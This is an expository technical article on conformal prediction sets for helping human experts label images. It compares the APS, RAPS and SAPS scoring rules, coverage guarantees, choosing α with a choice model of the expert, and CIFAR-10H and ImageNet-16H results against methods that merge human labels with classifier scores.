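Adaptive prediction sets, or APS, use a running total. A label's nonconformity score is the sum of the classifier's scores for that label and every label ranked above it. In the version that Angelopoulos and Bates describe, the system adds labels from the top until the total reaches the threshold, so no set is empty. Suppose the calibration cases give an APS threshold of 0.95. The three images from the first table then get very different sets:

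| Image | Labels under the 1 − score rule | Labels under APS |
|---|---|---|
| Ship at sea | 1 | 2 |
| Blurred cat | 2 | 3 |
| Dark smear | 0 | 10 |

APS gives the expert the full list for the smear, which is sensible when the classifier is very uncertain. But it also adds "airplane" to the set for an obvious ship, because the ship's score of 0.93 falls just short of the threshold. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in general terms: APS helps with empty sets but produces much larger sets than the simpler rule.

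Regularized adaptive prediction sets, or RAPS, keep the running total and add a penalty for low-ranked labels. The full score is

RAPS score = APS score + λ × max(0, rank − r)

where λ is the size of the penalty and r is the last rank that escapes it. With λ = 0.1 and r = 2, the tenth label's score rises by 0.8, so it rarely enters any set. This trims the long tails that APS gives to hard images. Many versions of APS and RAPS also multiply the last score in the running total by a random number between 0 and 1, to bring coverage closer to the target. The sets remain nested as long as this random number stays the same for a given image, as the definition in *An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction* (2023) requires.

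Sorted adaptive prediction sets (SAPS) use only the classifier's highest score and the rank of each label. Every label below the top one gets that score plus an amount that grows with its rank. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) argues that removing the individual probabilities from APS makes its sets much smaller. But ranks alone can't distinguish easy images from hard ones, so easy images would get needlessly large sets. SAPS keeps the highest score to restore some of that distinction.

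The best rule is harder to identify. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020), which introduced RAPS, found that RAPS sets on ImageNet were much smaller on average than APS sets, and smaller for easy images than for hard ones. A more recent comparison by Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, shows no such clear advantage. The table gives the average set sizes from the 2026 comparison on CIFAR-100 (100 labels) and ImageNet (1,000 labels).

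| Dataset and coverage target | APS | RAPS | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 3.17 | 3.13 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-100, 95% | 6.91 | 8.17 | 7.47 |
| CIFAR-100, 99% | 25.79 | 30.88 | 29.80 |
| ImageNet, 90% | 1.60 | 1.77 | 1.67 |
| ImageNet, 95% | 3.99 | 4.22 | 3.67 |
| ImageNet, 99% | 39.08 | 37.01 | 35.97 |

APS gives the smallest sets in three rows and SAPS in the other three. Coverage affects set size far more than the choice of rule does. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% on CIFAR-100 makes the sets eight to ten times as large, so covering the last few cases leaves the expert with many more labels to reject.

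All of these rules also depend on the classifier's scores, which can be high for a wrong label. Akhavan Attar and colleagues describe two CIFAR-100 images whose top labels scored 1.0 and 0.998. The first label was right, but the second image's true label ranked 27th. Under the threshold of 0.85 used above, both images would get a single label, and a strict system would leave the expert no chance of getting the second one right. The researchers propose reweighting the nonconformity scores using the network's raw outputs, the values it has before converting them into scores that add up to 1. At 95% coverage on CIFAR-100, this reduced the average RAPS set from 8.17 labels to 6.18.

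### Coverage is an average over cases

A system can reach 90% coverage while failing completely on some kinds of case. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a system that always covers a group making up 90% of cases and never covers the other 10%. On CIFAR-10H, where the ten classes are equally common, the sets could include the true label for every image in nine classes but for no image of a cat. A strict system with these sets would meet its coverage target, but no expert using it could label a cat correctly.

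Less extreme versions of this are common. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the 1 − score rule gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover easy groups too often and hard groups too rarely. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) describes APS as covering different subgroups better but producing larger sets. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), the 1 − score rule came close to the coverage target on average but sometimes fell below it, while APS and RAPS stayed above it with larger sets.

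Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, shows the same effect when a model predicts a number and the conformal method puts an interval of constant width around it. Overall coverage is 90%, but it is close to 100% where the data have little noise and far below 90% where they have a lot. Cotton criticizes how people interpret conformal guarantees, yet lists shortlisting among the uses for which the method is often ideal, because coverage is the goal there. For an expert who chooses from the shortlist, coverage is only part of the goal, and help matters most in the hard cases.

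Networks trained on unbalanced data are less confident about classes with few training examples, and Akhavan Attar and colleagues note that standard conformal sets then too often omit those classes when they are the correct label. When they trained a network on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, average coverage stayed at 90%, but the average APS set grew from 3.17 labels to 8.44.

A designer can protect individual classes by computing a separate threshold for each one, as Zwart does. Every class then needs enough calibration cases. At α = 0.1 the minimum is nine, because with eight cases the position in step 3 is the ninth, which doesn't exist. A class with fewer than nine cases has no usable threshold, so its label has to go into every set.

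Tibshirani and colleagues give a new proof that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual image without making the sets useless. If a method offered that guarantee for every possible source of data, its set for any image, apart from a few repeated inputs, would have to contain on average at least a share 1 − α of all the labels. With ten labels and α = 0.1, that is at least nine labels. A system could do just as well by ignoring the image and showing all ten labels 90% of the time and none otherwise.

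Angelopoulos and Bates recommend that designers check coverage separately for different groups and for different set sizes. Single-label sets deserve the closest attention in a strict system, because the expert cannot correct them. Zwart shows that two systems with the same coverage can differ in how often they produce a single label and in how often that label is wrong.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

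Exchangeability fails when the new cases come from a different source than the calibration cases. Suppose the designer calibrates on clear photographs and the expert then receives blurred ones. The classifier will give the true labels lower scores, but the threshold will stay at 0.85 until someone recalibrates it. If the true label's nonconformity score is at or below 0.85 for only 75% of the blurred images, coverage is 75%, whatever α the designer chose.

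Ramos and colleagues measure how much such changes can affect coverage by comparing its actual distribution with the Beta distribution it would follow without them. They use the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one distribution's values must move to match the other's. Average coverage can't differ from the Beta distribution's average by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.04 and that average is 0.90, average coverage is at least 0.86. The same bound applies when the calibration cases depend on one another, as several photographs of one animal might. To use the bound, a designer has to know something about how the data have changed.

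Prediction sets don't always grow much when an image is unfamiliar, so their size is an unreliable warning to the expert. Akhavan Attar and colleagues gave a CIFAR-100 classifier photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes. They treated these images as belonging to classes the network had never seen, so a small set would be falsely reassuring. At a 90% target, the average APS set grew from 3.17 labels to 6.18, but RAPS sets grew only from 3.13 to 3.70 and SAPS sets from 2.87 to 3.78, increases an expert would hardly notice. With their reweighting, the average APS set grew to 86.76 of the 100 labels, while the average RAPS set still had only 5.53.

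## Choosing the set size with a model of the expert

Conformal prediction keeps coverage close to 1 − α for any α, but the designer still has to find the α that makes the expert most accurate. Measuring that accuracy directly would mean asking people to label images under hundreds of values of α. Straitouri and colleagues instead predict how people would choose from a set of labels, using only labels that people gave without seeing a set.

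### Searching the thresholds

The search needs the expert's unaided labels to estimate the confusion matrix, a calibration set of m cases to set the thresholds, and an estimation set of another m labelled cases to predict the expert's accuracy.

Because m calibration cases allow only m thresholds, the designer can try them all by setting α to 1 − i/(m + 1) for i = 1, 2, …, m. With 99 calibration cases, these values run from 0.99 down to 0.01. For each α, the designer builds a set for every estimation case and predicts how often the expert would be right, then keeps the α with the highest predicted accuracy. Sorting the scores once lets the program reuse most of its work from one threshold to the next, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of cases times the number of labels.

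### Predicting a choice from the confusion matrix

Suppose people who label cat photographs without help answer "cat" 88% of the time, "dog" 8%, "deer" 1.5%, "frog" 1.2% and "ship" 0.1%, with the other five labels sharing the last 1.2%. These invented figures form one row of a confusion matrix. C(y, y′) is the share of cases with true label y that people label y′, so C(cat, dog) is 0.08. (The two labels in brackets distinguish it from C, the coverage.)

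If the set S contains the true label y, the predicted chance that the expert picks it is

C(y, y) / (sum of C(y, y′) over every label y′ in S)

This keeps the expert's unaided answers that are still available and rescales them to add up to 1. It gives the following predictions for the cat photographs:

| Labels in the set | Calculation | Chance of picking cat |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.88 / 1 | 0.880 |
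| cat, dog | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.917 |
| All except dog | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.957 |
| cat, ship | 0.88 / 0.881 | 0.999 |
| cat | 0.88 / 0.88 | 1 |

The expert's accuracy depends more on which wrong labels stay in the set than on how many stay. The expert mislabels 8.3% of cat photographs when choosing between cat and dog, but only 4.3% when choosing from nine labels that don't include dog. The classifier may well keep dog in the set, because it often confuses the same animals as the expert does. Because the sets are nested, the search can't remove dog and keep a lower-scoring label.

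The formula is a version of the multinomial logit model, which economists and psychologists use to describe choices among a fixed list of options. Each option has a utility u, and people choose it with probability proportional to e^u. Straitouri and colleagues set u to the logarithm of C(y, y′), so e^u is the entry in the confusion matrix. According to *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020), the model is popular partly because it is easy to fit to data, its predictions have a simple form, and its parameters are easy to interpret.

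Removing a wrong label never increases the denominator, so the predicted accuracy on a covered case never falls. The model therefore always satisfies monotonicity. It applies only to strict systems. Straitouri and colleagues note that discrete choice theory offers little guidance on what experts do when they may answer outside the set.

### The independence assumption

The rescaling relies on an assumption called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this assumption, the ratio between the chances of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is on the list. If people choose cat eleven times as often as dog from the full list, they must also do so when cat and dog are the only options.

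*RLHF and IIA* (2023) uses a guess about someone's favourite pet to show how the logit model can fail. If "dog" and "cat" are equally likely answers, each has a probability of 1/2. Adding "feline" with the same utility gives all three answers a probability of 1/3 under the logit model, even though "feline" is only another word for cat. A more sensible model would leave "dog" at 1/2 and split the other half between "cat" and "feline".

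Experiments have found similar failures in people. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) lists three kinds of addition that change the ratio between the choice probabilities of existing options: a near-duplicate of one option, a similar option, and a decoy clearly worse than one of the others. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (2020) concludes from behavioural experiments that people often violate the assumption. Much of this evidence comes from consumer choice, where there is no correct answer. It gives good reason to doubt the assumption for image labels but doesn't show how large the error would be.

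Labelling also has its own problem, because a confusion matrix averages over easy and hard images. Suppose half of the cat photographs are clear, and everyone recognises the cat. The other half are blurred, and people answer "cat" 76% of the time and "dog" 16%. The averages over both halves are 88% and 8%. Suppose the classifier gives the set {cat} for the clear photographs and {cat, dog} for the blurred ones. Using the averages, the formula predicts that the expert will get 0.88/0.96, or 91.7%, of the blurred ones right. Using the rates for the blurred photographs alone, it predicts 0.76/0.92, or 82.6%. Over all the cat photographs, the averaged matrix overstates accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, even though the independence assumption holds within each half.

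Straitouri and colleagues partly address this in a second version of the model, which has separate confusion matrices for easy, medium and hard images. They define difficulty by how many people labelled an image correctly without help, though images still vary within each group. On CIFAR-10H, this version lowered the simulated expert's accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

### Estimating accuracy at each threshold

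The designer estimates the expert's accuracy at a given threshold by averaging the predicted chance that the expert picks the true label across the estimation set. Cases where the shortlist omits the true label count as zero. The table shows this calculation for four cat photographs at three values of α, using the invented confusion matrix above.

| Photograph | Small α | Medium α | Large α |
|---|---|---|---|
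| 1 | {cat, dog}: 0.917 | {cat}: 1 | {cat}: 1 |
| 2 | {cat, dog, deer}: 0.903 | {cat, dog}: 0.917 | {cat}: 1 |
| 3 | {cat, dog, deer}: 0.903 | {cat, dog}: 0.917 | {dog}: 0 |
| 4 | {cat, deer, frog}: 0.970 | {cat, frog}: 0.987 | {frog}: 0 |
| Average | 0.923 | 0.955 | 0.500 |

The designer would choose the medium α. Moving from the small α to the medium one removes only wrong labels, so every prediction improves. The large α makes the second photograph trivial to label, but it removes the true label from the third and fourth. A real estimation set contains every class, and each case uses the row of the confusion matrix for its true label.

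### What the guarantee promises

An estimate from a limited number of cases can be too high or too low. Straitouri and colleagues bound this error with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent values between 0 and 1. The chance that an average of m such values exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−2mε²), and the same limit applies to falling short. Setting this limit equal to an accepted failure rate δ and solving for ε gives

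ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

That is the margin for a single threshold. The search compares m of them, so the designer replaces δ with δ/m to make all the estimates reliable at once:

ε = √(ln(m/δ) / (2m))

If every estimate is within ε of the true accuracy, the chosen threshold's true accuracy is at most 2ε below the best threshold's, which is the bound given earlier. The best threshold's estimate is at most ε below its true accuracy. The chosen threshold's estimate is at least as high, because the search picked the highest, and its true accuracy is at most ε below that estimate.

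Straitouri and colleagues set δ to 0.1 throughout and use m = 1,500 for CIFAR-10H. This makes ε about 0.057, so the guarantee allows the chosen threshold to be up to 2ε, or about 11.3 percentage points, less accurate than the best one. An unaided person is already 94.7% accurate and can gain at most 5.3 points. Even if the best threshold made the expert perfect, the guarantee would ensure only 88.7% accuracy, six points worse than working alone. Reducing 2ε to 5.3 points would take about 8,000 cases in each of the two sets if they were the same size, and CIFAR-10H has only 10,000 images.

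The designer therefore has to test the chosen threshold on new cases to show a gain. This test can be much more precise, because the threshold is fixed beforehand and the margin no longer has to cover m thresholds at once. With the 7,000 CIFAR-10H images left for testing, Hoeffding's margin for one threshold is about 1.3 points.

The guarantee is also loose because it covers the worst case. Hoeffding's inequality allows for values spread as widely as possible between 0 and 1, but an accurate expert's values are mostly close to 1. If they average 0.98 over 1,500 cases, the standard error is at most 0.4 percentage points, while ε is 5.7 percentage points. Neighbouring thresholds also give nearly identical sets, so the errors in their estimates tend to be correlated. Straitouri and colleagues suggest tighter alternatives to Hoeffding's inequality.

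More data would shrink ε, but Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for the random selection of cases in the estimation set. If the confusion matrix is inaccurate, or people don't choose as the formula predicts, the estimates can be wrong by more than ε however many cases the designer collects.

### Results with simulated experts

The artificial tasks each had 10,000 cases described by 20 numbers, and the classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Straitouri and colleagues drew the simulated expert's answers from the same choice formula that the search uses. Except in the separate tests described below, the results therefore show how well the search works when its model of the expert is correct.

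Accuracy rose with α up to the best value and fell beyond it, as in the four-photograph example. More accurate experts did best with a smaller α, and therefore with larger sets on average. Their sets also varied more in size from case to case. With top-k sets, which have a fixed size, more accurate experts again did best with more labels, but accuracy was always lower than with sets whose size could vary.

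*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme types of person, which help explain why better experts need larger sets. An "expert verifier" always finds the true label if it is in the set, so only coverage matters and the full list is best. A "random guesser" picks any label in the set with equal probability. The guesser's chance of being right is the average probability of the labels in the set, which is highest when the set contains only the most probable label. The logit model produces a verifier when unaided accuracy is perfect and a guesser when every entry in the confusion matrix is equal. Most experts fall between these extremes, and the best set grows as they become more like the verifier.

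The benefit also increased with the number of possible labels. The table gives the simulated expert's accuracy with the system for six pairings. The calibration and estimation sets each had 1,200 cases.

| Expert alone | Classifier alone | Together, 10 labels | Together, 50 labels | Together, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
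| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

With 100 labels, even the 0.9 expert gains three points from a 0.3 classifier.

Straitouri and colleagues summarise this trend as an average relative gain over the expert alone, which rises from 48% with 10 labels to 69% with 100 when m is 400. Most of that average gain comes from the weakest experts. With 10 labels, the 0.3 expert's accuracy rises by about 122% on average over the four classifiers, compared with about 4% for the 0.9 expert. The measure also doesn't account for the classifier's own accuracy, so a weak expert can show a large gain while being only slightly more accurate than the classifier.

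The search needed far less data than the guarantee implies. With 10 labels, the average relative gain was 47.6% at m = 160 and 48.7% at m = 1,200, although the guarantee allows a loss of 30 percentage points at m = 160.

### How the expert's errors affect the gain

The simulated experts in these tasks spread their errors almost evenly over the wrong labels, which makes a shortlist unusually helpful. Suppose an expert is right half the time on a task with 100 labels, and the errors fall evenly on the other 99. Cutting the list to ten labels, including the true one, raises the predicted accuracy to 92%, because the nine remaining wrong labels account for few of the expert's errors. Real errors are often more concentrated, as in the cat example, where two-thirds of the errors are "dog". If the same 12% of errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, an expert choosing from {cat, dog}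 would be wrong 1.5% of the time instead of 8.3%.

Later simulations by De Toni and colleagues suggest that this matters. They took the expert's confusion matrix from a second trained model, which probably confused many of the same similar-looking classes as the classifier. With 10 labels, an expert with accuracy 0.485 and a classifier with accuracy 0.5 reached only 0.588 together using the 1 − score rule. An expert at 0.693 and a classifier at 0.7 reached 0.799, compared with 0.87 in the earlier simulations. These gains are a little over half as large as the earlier ones, even though De Toni and colleagues reported the α that worked best on the test cases. The artificial tasks also differed in other ways, so the pattern of errors may not explain the whole difference.

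Straitouri and colleagues also tested what happens when the independence assumption fails. In the basic model, removing a wrong label divides its share of the answers among all the remaining labels in proportion to their own shares. In this test, a fraction s of the removed labels' share was split equally among the wrong labels still in the set. At s = 0, which is the basic model, the set {cat, ship} gives an accuracy of 0.999. Accuracy falls to 0.936 at s = 0.5 and to 0.88 at s = 1, the extreme case described earlier. The set {cat, dog} also gives 0.88 at s = 1, so it no longer matters which wrong label remains.

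The search still assumed independence when it chose α, but the simulated experts benefited even when that assumption was strongly violated. On CIFAR-10H they gained even at s = 1, because many sets contained only the true label. However, on covered cases these experts never do worse than they would alone, so the test leaves out people whom a shorter list might mislead, for instance because they take an unexpected label as a hint.

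De Toni and colleagues later compared the model's predictions with people's actual choices from prediction sets on ImageNet-16H, at noise level 110. The model tended to overestimate people's accuracy, but its predictions followed the same general trend as α changed. Averaging easy and hard images could produce such an overestimate, although the comparison doesn't identify the cause. A search that relies on an overly optimistic model can still find a good α if the model's errors are similar across thresholds. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, however, thresholds learned from people's actual choices gave higher accuracy than the one this search selected, so the errors were not similar enough to make the search the best available method.

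## The CIFAR-10H simulations

The best-known figures for prediction sets come from simulations on CIFAR-10H. Straitouri and colleagues built a confusion matrix from the labels that people had given the images unaided, then used the choice model from the previous section to simulate which label an expert would pick from each recommended set. No one used the system, so every accuracy they report for an expert with the sets is a prediction about how people would choose.

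They used three pretrained neural networks (ResNet-110, PreResNet-110 and DenseNet). They randomly split the 10,000 images into 1,500 for calibration, 1,500 for estimation and 7,000 for testing. They then used the search to choose α and had the simulated expert label the test images. For comparison, they also gave the expert top-k sets, using the k that worked best on the test images. Alone, the expert has an accuracy of 0.947.

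| Classifier | Classifier alone | Simulated expert with the best top-k sets | Simulated expert with the sets of varying size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.928 | 0.967 | 0.987 |
| PreResNet-110 | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| DenseNet | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.990 |

Out of every 1,000 images, the expert alone gets 53 wrong and DenseNet alone gets 36 wrong, but the expert with DenseNet's sets gets 10 wrong. The simulated team shows complementarity with all three classifiers. It makes 75% to 81% fewer errors than the expert alone, and it makes 82% fewer than ResNet-110 alone, 80% fewer than PreResNet-110 alone and 72% fewer than DenseNet alone.

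The choice of classifier has little effect on the simulated expert's accuracy. ResNet-110 makes twice as many errors as DenseNet, yet the expert is almost as accurate with ResNet-110's sets as with DenseNet's. A weaker classifier needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, which leaves more decisions to an expert who is already good at this task.

### Why most sets hold a single label

Under a strict system, accuracy cannot exceed coverage, so at least 98.7% of the sets must have contained the true label. These classifiers usually rank the true label first, so they can reach that coverage with few extra labels. Straitouri and colleagues report that the sets averaged close to one label for all three classifiers.

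*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) reports average set sizes for the same dataset of 1.17 labels at α = 1%, 1.01 at 3% and 0.97 at 5%. Some sets must be empty at 5%, since the average is below 1. If no set is empty at 1%, at least 83% of the images get a single label, so the classifier decides those and the expert decides at most 17%.

A top-k system shows the expert the same number of labels for every image, so it can't leave the easy images to the classifier and the hard ones to the expert. With k = 1 the classifier decides everything, and with k = 2 the expert has to reject a wrong label even for an obvious ship. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images are clear and the simulated expert picks the wrong one of two labels on 2% of them. That adds 18 errors, which single-label sets would have prevented. On the other 100 images, two labels may be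 too few to include the true one. In the simulations, the best top-k sets left 20 to 33 errors per 1,000 images, at least twice as many as the sets of varying size.

### How the simulated expert differs from a person

The simulations used the same choice model to select α and to generate the expert's answers in the test. The test can therefore show that the search works on new images, but not that people choose as the model predicts. On ImageNet-16H, where De Toni and colleagues could check its predictions, the model tended to overestimate people's accuracy.

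Because the model ignores how hard each image is, the expert's errors are also independent of the classifier's once the true class is known. This may make the single-label sets look more useful than they are. If 830 of 1,000 images get a single label and the expert's 53 errors fall evenly, about 44 of them are on those 830 images. The classifier's label is the answer for those images, so nearly all 44 errors disappear. But real people seldom mislabel a clear image, and the images on which a classifier is confident are probably clearer than average. More of a real person's errors would then fall on the images with several labels, where the person still has to choose.

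Straitouri and colleagues partly addressed this with a version of the model that has three difficulty levels, though images still vary within each level. The table shows the simulated expert's errors per 1,000 images with each classifier's sets.

| Classifier | One confusion matrix | Three difficulty levels | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 13 | 19 | 46% |
| PreResNet-110 | 11 | 17 | 55% |
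| DenseNet | 10 | 13 | 30% |

Accuracy falls only to 0.981, 0.983 and 0.987, and the expert still makes about a third as many errors as the expert or the classifier alone, whichever is more accurate. Reducing the calibration and estimation sets from 1,500 cases each to 200 lowers the relative gain over the expert alone by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

### The stress test

In the test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the simulated expert benefited from the system even at the most severe setting, s = 1, where a set helps only if it contains only the true label.

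A rough calculation shows why this test changes so little on CIFAR-10H. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the sets miss the true label on 10, contain only the true label on 820, and contain the true label along with others on 170. The expert's choice affects accuracy only on those 170 images. At s = 1, the expert gets 94.7% of them right, or 161, for a total of 981 correct answers.

But this calculation still assumes that the expert errs equally often on clear and blurred images. If 40 of the 53 errors fell on the 170 doubtful images, the expert would label only 130 of those images correctly at s = 1. The total would be 950, barely above the expert's 947 alone and below DenseNet's 964. These figures are invented, and s = 1 is an extreme case, but they show that the system could lose its lead over the classifier if both assumptions failed together. The stress test did not include that combination.

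### Merging the expert's label with the classifier's scores

The main rival to prediction sets lets the expert label the image first, without help, and uses a formula to merge that label with the classifier's scores. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, start by calibrating the scores so that they match how often each label is right. If the expert answers h, the merged probability of each label y is

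P(y) = C(y, h) × f(y) / (sum of C(y′, h) × f(y′) over every label y′)

Here f(y) is the calibrated score for y, and C(y, h) is the share of images with true label y that people label h. The system outputs the label with the highest merged probability.

The blurred cat had calibrated scores of 0.48 for dog and 0.44 for cat. If the expert answers "cat", and people give that answer for 88% of cats and 6% of dogs, then cat gets a weight of 0.88 × 0.44 = 0.387 and dog gets 0.06 × 0.48 = 0.029. If we ignore the other eight labels, the merged probability of cat is 93%, so the expert has corrected the classifier. The merged answer can also differ from the expert's. Kerrigan and colleagues show a distorted photograph of a bear that a person labelled "dog". The classifier's calibrated score for bear was 0.78, and the merged answer was bear, with a probability of 0.74.

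Existing datasets of human labels are enough to test this method, because the expert never sees the classifier's output and the formula needs a label that someone gave unaided. Kerrigan and colleagues drew one human label for each CIFAR-10H image, fitted the formula on 5,000 images and tested it on 3,000. The people alone had an accuracy of 0.954.

| Classifier | Classifier alone | Merged with one real label | Fewer errors than the better party alone |
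|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 17% |
| ResNet-164 | 0.939 | 0.972 | 40% |
| PreResNet-164 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 47% |
| DenseNet | 0.968 | 0.980 | 38% |

Most of this gain depends on the classifier's scores. When Kerrigan and colleagues combined only the human's label and the classifier's label, the result was slightly less accurate than the better of the two alone for three of the four networks.

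*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* describes a more elaborate way to merge answers, which also uses the person's confidence rating. In its statistical model, the person and the classifier each have a hidden score for every label, and the model estimates how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. The formula used by Kerrigan and colleagues instead assumes that the person's answer and the classifier's scores are independent once the true label is known.

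### Do people and classifiers err independently on CIFAR-10H?

Kerrigan and colleagues tested this assumption, which is also built into the simulated expert. They measured how much information the person's label gives about the classifier's label when the true label is known. This measure is zero if the two are independent. On CIFAR-10H they found 0.030 to 0.043 bits, depending on the network, and concluded that there was little or no dependence. On ImageNet-16H, the values for the VGG-19 network rose from 0.119 bits at the mildest distortion to 0.314 bits at the harshest.

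The CIFAR-10H values are less reassuring than they look, because errors are so rare that even a large overlap produces a small value. If a person is wrong on 4.6% of images and a classifier on 3.3%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1.5 images in 1,000. If both were wrong on 10 in 1,000, almost seven times as many, their patterns of right and wrong answers would still share only about 0.018 bits of information, less than any of the measured values. The measurements therefore don't rule out this much overlap, though they don't prove it either, because limited data tends to push such estimates up.

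When the independence assumption fails, merging counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the classifier's scores already reflect everything the person sees in a photograph, and correctly give cat a 70% chance and dog 30%. If the person answers "dog", those chances don't change. But if people answer "dog" for 8% of cats and 88% of dogs, the formula raises the chance of dog to 82.5% and outputs "dog", which is wrong 70% of the time.

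Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that this problem remains even when the classifier's scores are exactly the true probabilities given the image. The merged probabilities are then wrong whenever the person sees the same image and does better than random guessing. They also adjusted how extreme a VGG-19 network's scores were and merged each version with real labels from ImageNet-16H. The best-calibrated version never gave the best merged result, and the pattern was similar on CIFAR-10H.

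Kerrigan and colleagues had found that calibrating the scores improved merged accuracy for all four CIFAR-10H networks. The two findings are compatible, because calibration can improve very overconfident scores without making them ideal for merging. Nalisnick and colleagues also simulated a case in which the classifier and the person had different information. The classifier saw a picture of a skin lesion, while the simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. The best-calibrated classifier did give the best merged result in that case.

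### Comparing the two approaches

Merging needs a full unaided answer from the expert for every image, so it saves the expert no work, and the formula determines the final label. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that if people can't see how the system reaches its final result, they may lose trust and eventually disengage. With prediction sets, the expert chooses the final label from a shorter list, though a single-label set leaves no choice.

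Merging needs less data than prediction sets do. Ten labelled images can be enough, because the method starts with reasonable assumptions about the person's errors and the classifier's overconfidence. A slower version works without any true labels. Prediction sets need a calibration set and an estimate of how people choose from a shortened list. Making that estimate from people's unaided labels requires further assumptions.

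On CIFAR-10H, the simulated expert with DenseNet's sets reached an accuracy of 0.990, while merging real labels with DenseNet's scores reached 0.980. These figures don't show that sets are better, because only the merging result reflects any tendency of real people to mislabel the same images as the classifier. The networks and the people's unaided accuracy also differed slightly between the two studies.

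The comparison is closer on ImageNet-16H, where Kerrigan and colleagues used a VGG-19 network, as did De Toni and colleagues, who simulated an expert choosing from conformal sets. The table shows each method's accuracy and, in brackets, its lead in percentage points over the more accurate of the person and the classifier in the same study.

| Noise level ω | Merged, real labels | Sets, simulated expert |
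|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.940 (+4.0) | 0.957 (+5.7) |
| 95 | 0.921 (+4.7) | 0.946 (+5.1) |
| 110 | 0.884 (+3.9) | 0.919 (+6.2) |
| 125 | 0.804 (+2.4) | 0.860 (+6.8) |

The sets have the larger lead at every level of distortion, and the difference is greatest at the harshest level. Kerrigan and colleagues also measured the strongest dependence between people and the classifier there. Shared errors reduce the gain from merging real labels, but the simulated expert doesn't share the classifier's errors, so part of the difference probably comes from the simulation. De Toni and colleagues also had a slightly more accurate version of the network, and they report the α that worked best on the test images.

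Paat and Shen tested both methods on CIFAR-10H with the same classifiers and found the opposite ranking. Merging reached 97.8% with DenseNet, 97.6% with PreResNet and 97.2% with ResNet, compared with 97.7%, 97.1% and 96.6% for a simulated single expert using prediction sets. The merging results are close to the original ones, but the prediction-set results are one to two percentage points below those of Straitouri and colleagues.

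The choice of α may explain much of this shortfall. Paat and Shen set α to 0.1%, which, with 1,000 calibration cases, makes the threshold equal to the highest nonconformity score among them. One badly misjudged image can then let unlikely labels into every set. With DenseNet, their sets averaged 3.75 labels instead of just over one. If they also used this α for the single expert, that expert had to decide many images that the classifier could have settled. They were mainly interested in groups of experts, for whom large sets may matter less.

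An average gain can also hide differences between people. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) pairs individual participants with individual models, with 500 pairs from CIFAR-10H and 4,000 from ImageNet-16H, and reports complementarity in only about 30% of pairs. Kerrigan and colleagues mixed labels from many participants, so their results don't show how many participants would have gained individually.

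The classifiers in recent work vary widely in accuracy. *PLACO* (2026) merges labels from several simulated people with a network that classifies only 56.7% of CIFAR-10H images correctly, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports 97.3% for a ResNet-50 network. That network alone is more accurate than Paat and Shen's simulated expert using sets from ResNet or PreResNet. It makes about 27 errors per 1,000 images, roughly half as many as an unaided person, so an expert using its sets could correct at most those 27.

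## Sets fitted to the labels an expert confuses

Conformal sets are nested, so tuning α to the expert changes where the classifier's ranking is cut, but not the order in which labels drop out. De Toni and colleagues show that even with the best cutoff, the resulting sets are often not the best ones for the expert. Including a label that the expert is prone to choose wrongly can do more harm than good, however high the classifier ranks it.

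### A probable label that is best left out

The paper's example is a single image with three possible labels. Label 1 is true with probability 0.40, label 2 with probability 0.35 and label 3 with probability 0.25. The classifier's scores match these probabilities exactly, so the problem does not come from poor scores.

When label 1 is true, the expert guesses, picking each of the three labels a third of the time. When label 2 or 3 is true, the expert picks it 60% of the time and label 1 the other 40%, so they never confuse 2 with 3. For smaller sets, the choice model from the earlier simulations rescales these rates to the labels that remain. A set's expected accuracy is the sum, over its labels, of the probability that the label is true times the chance that the expert would then pick it.

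| Set | Expert is right if 1 is true | Expert is right if 2 is true | Expert is right if 3 is true | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
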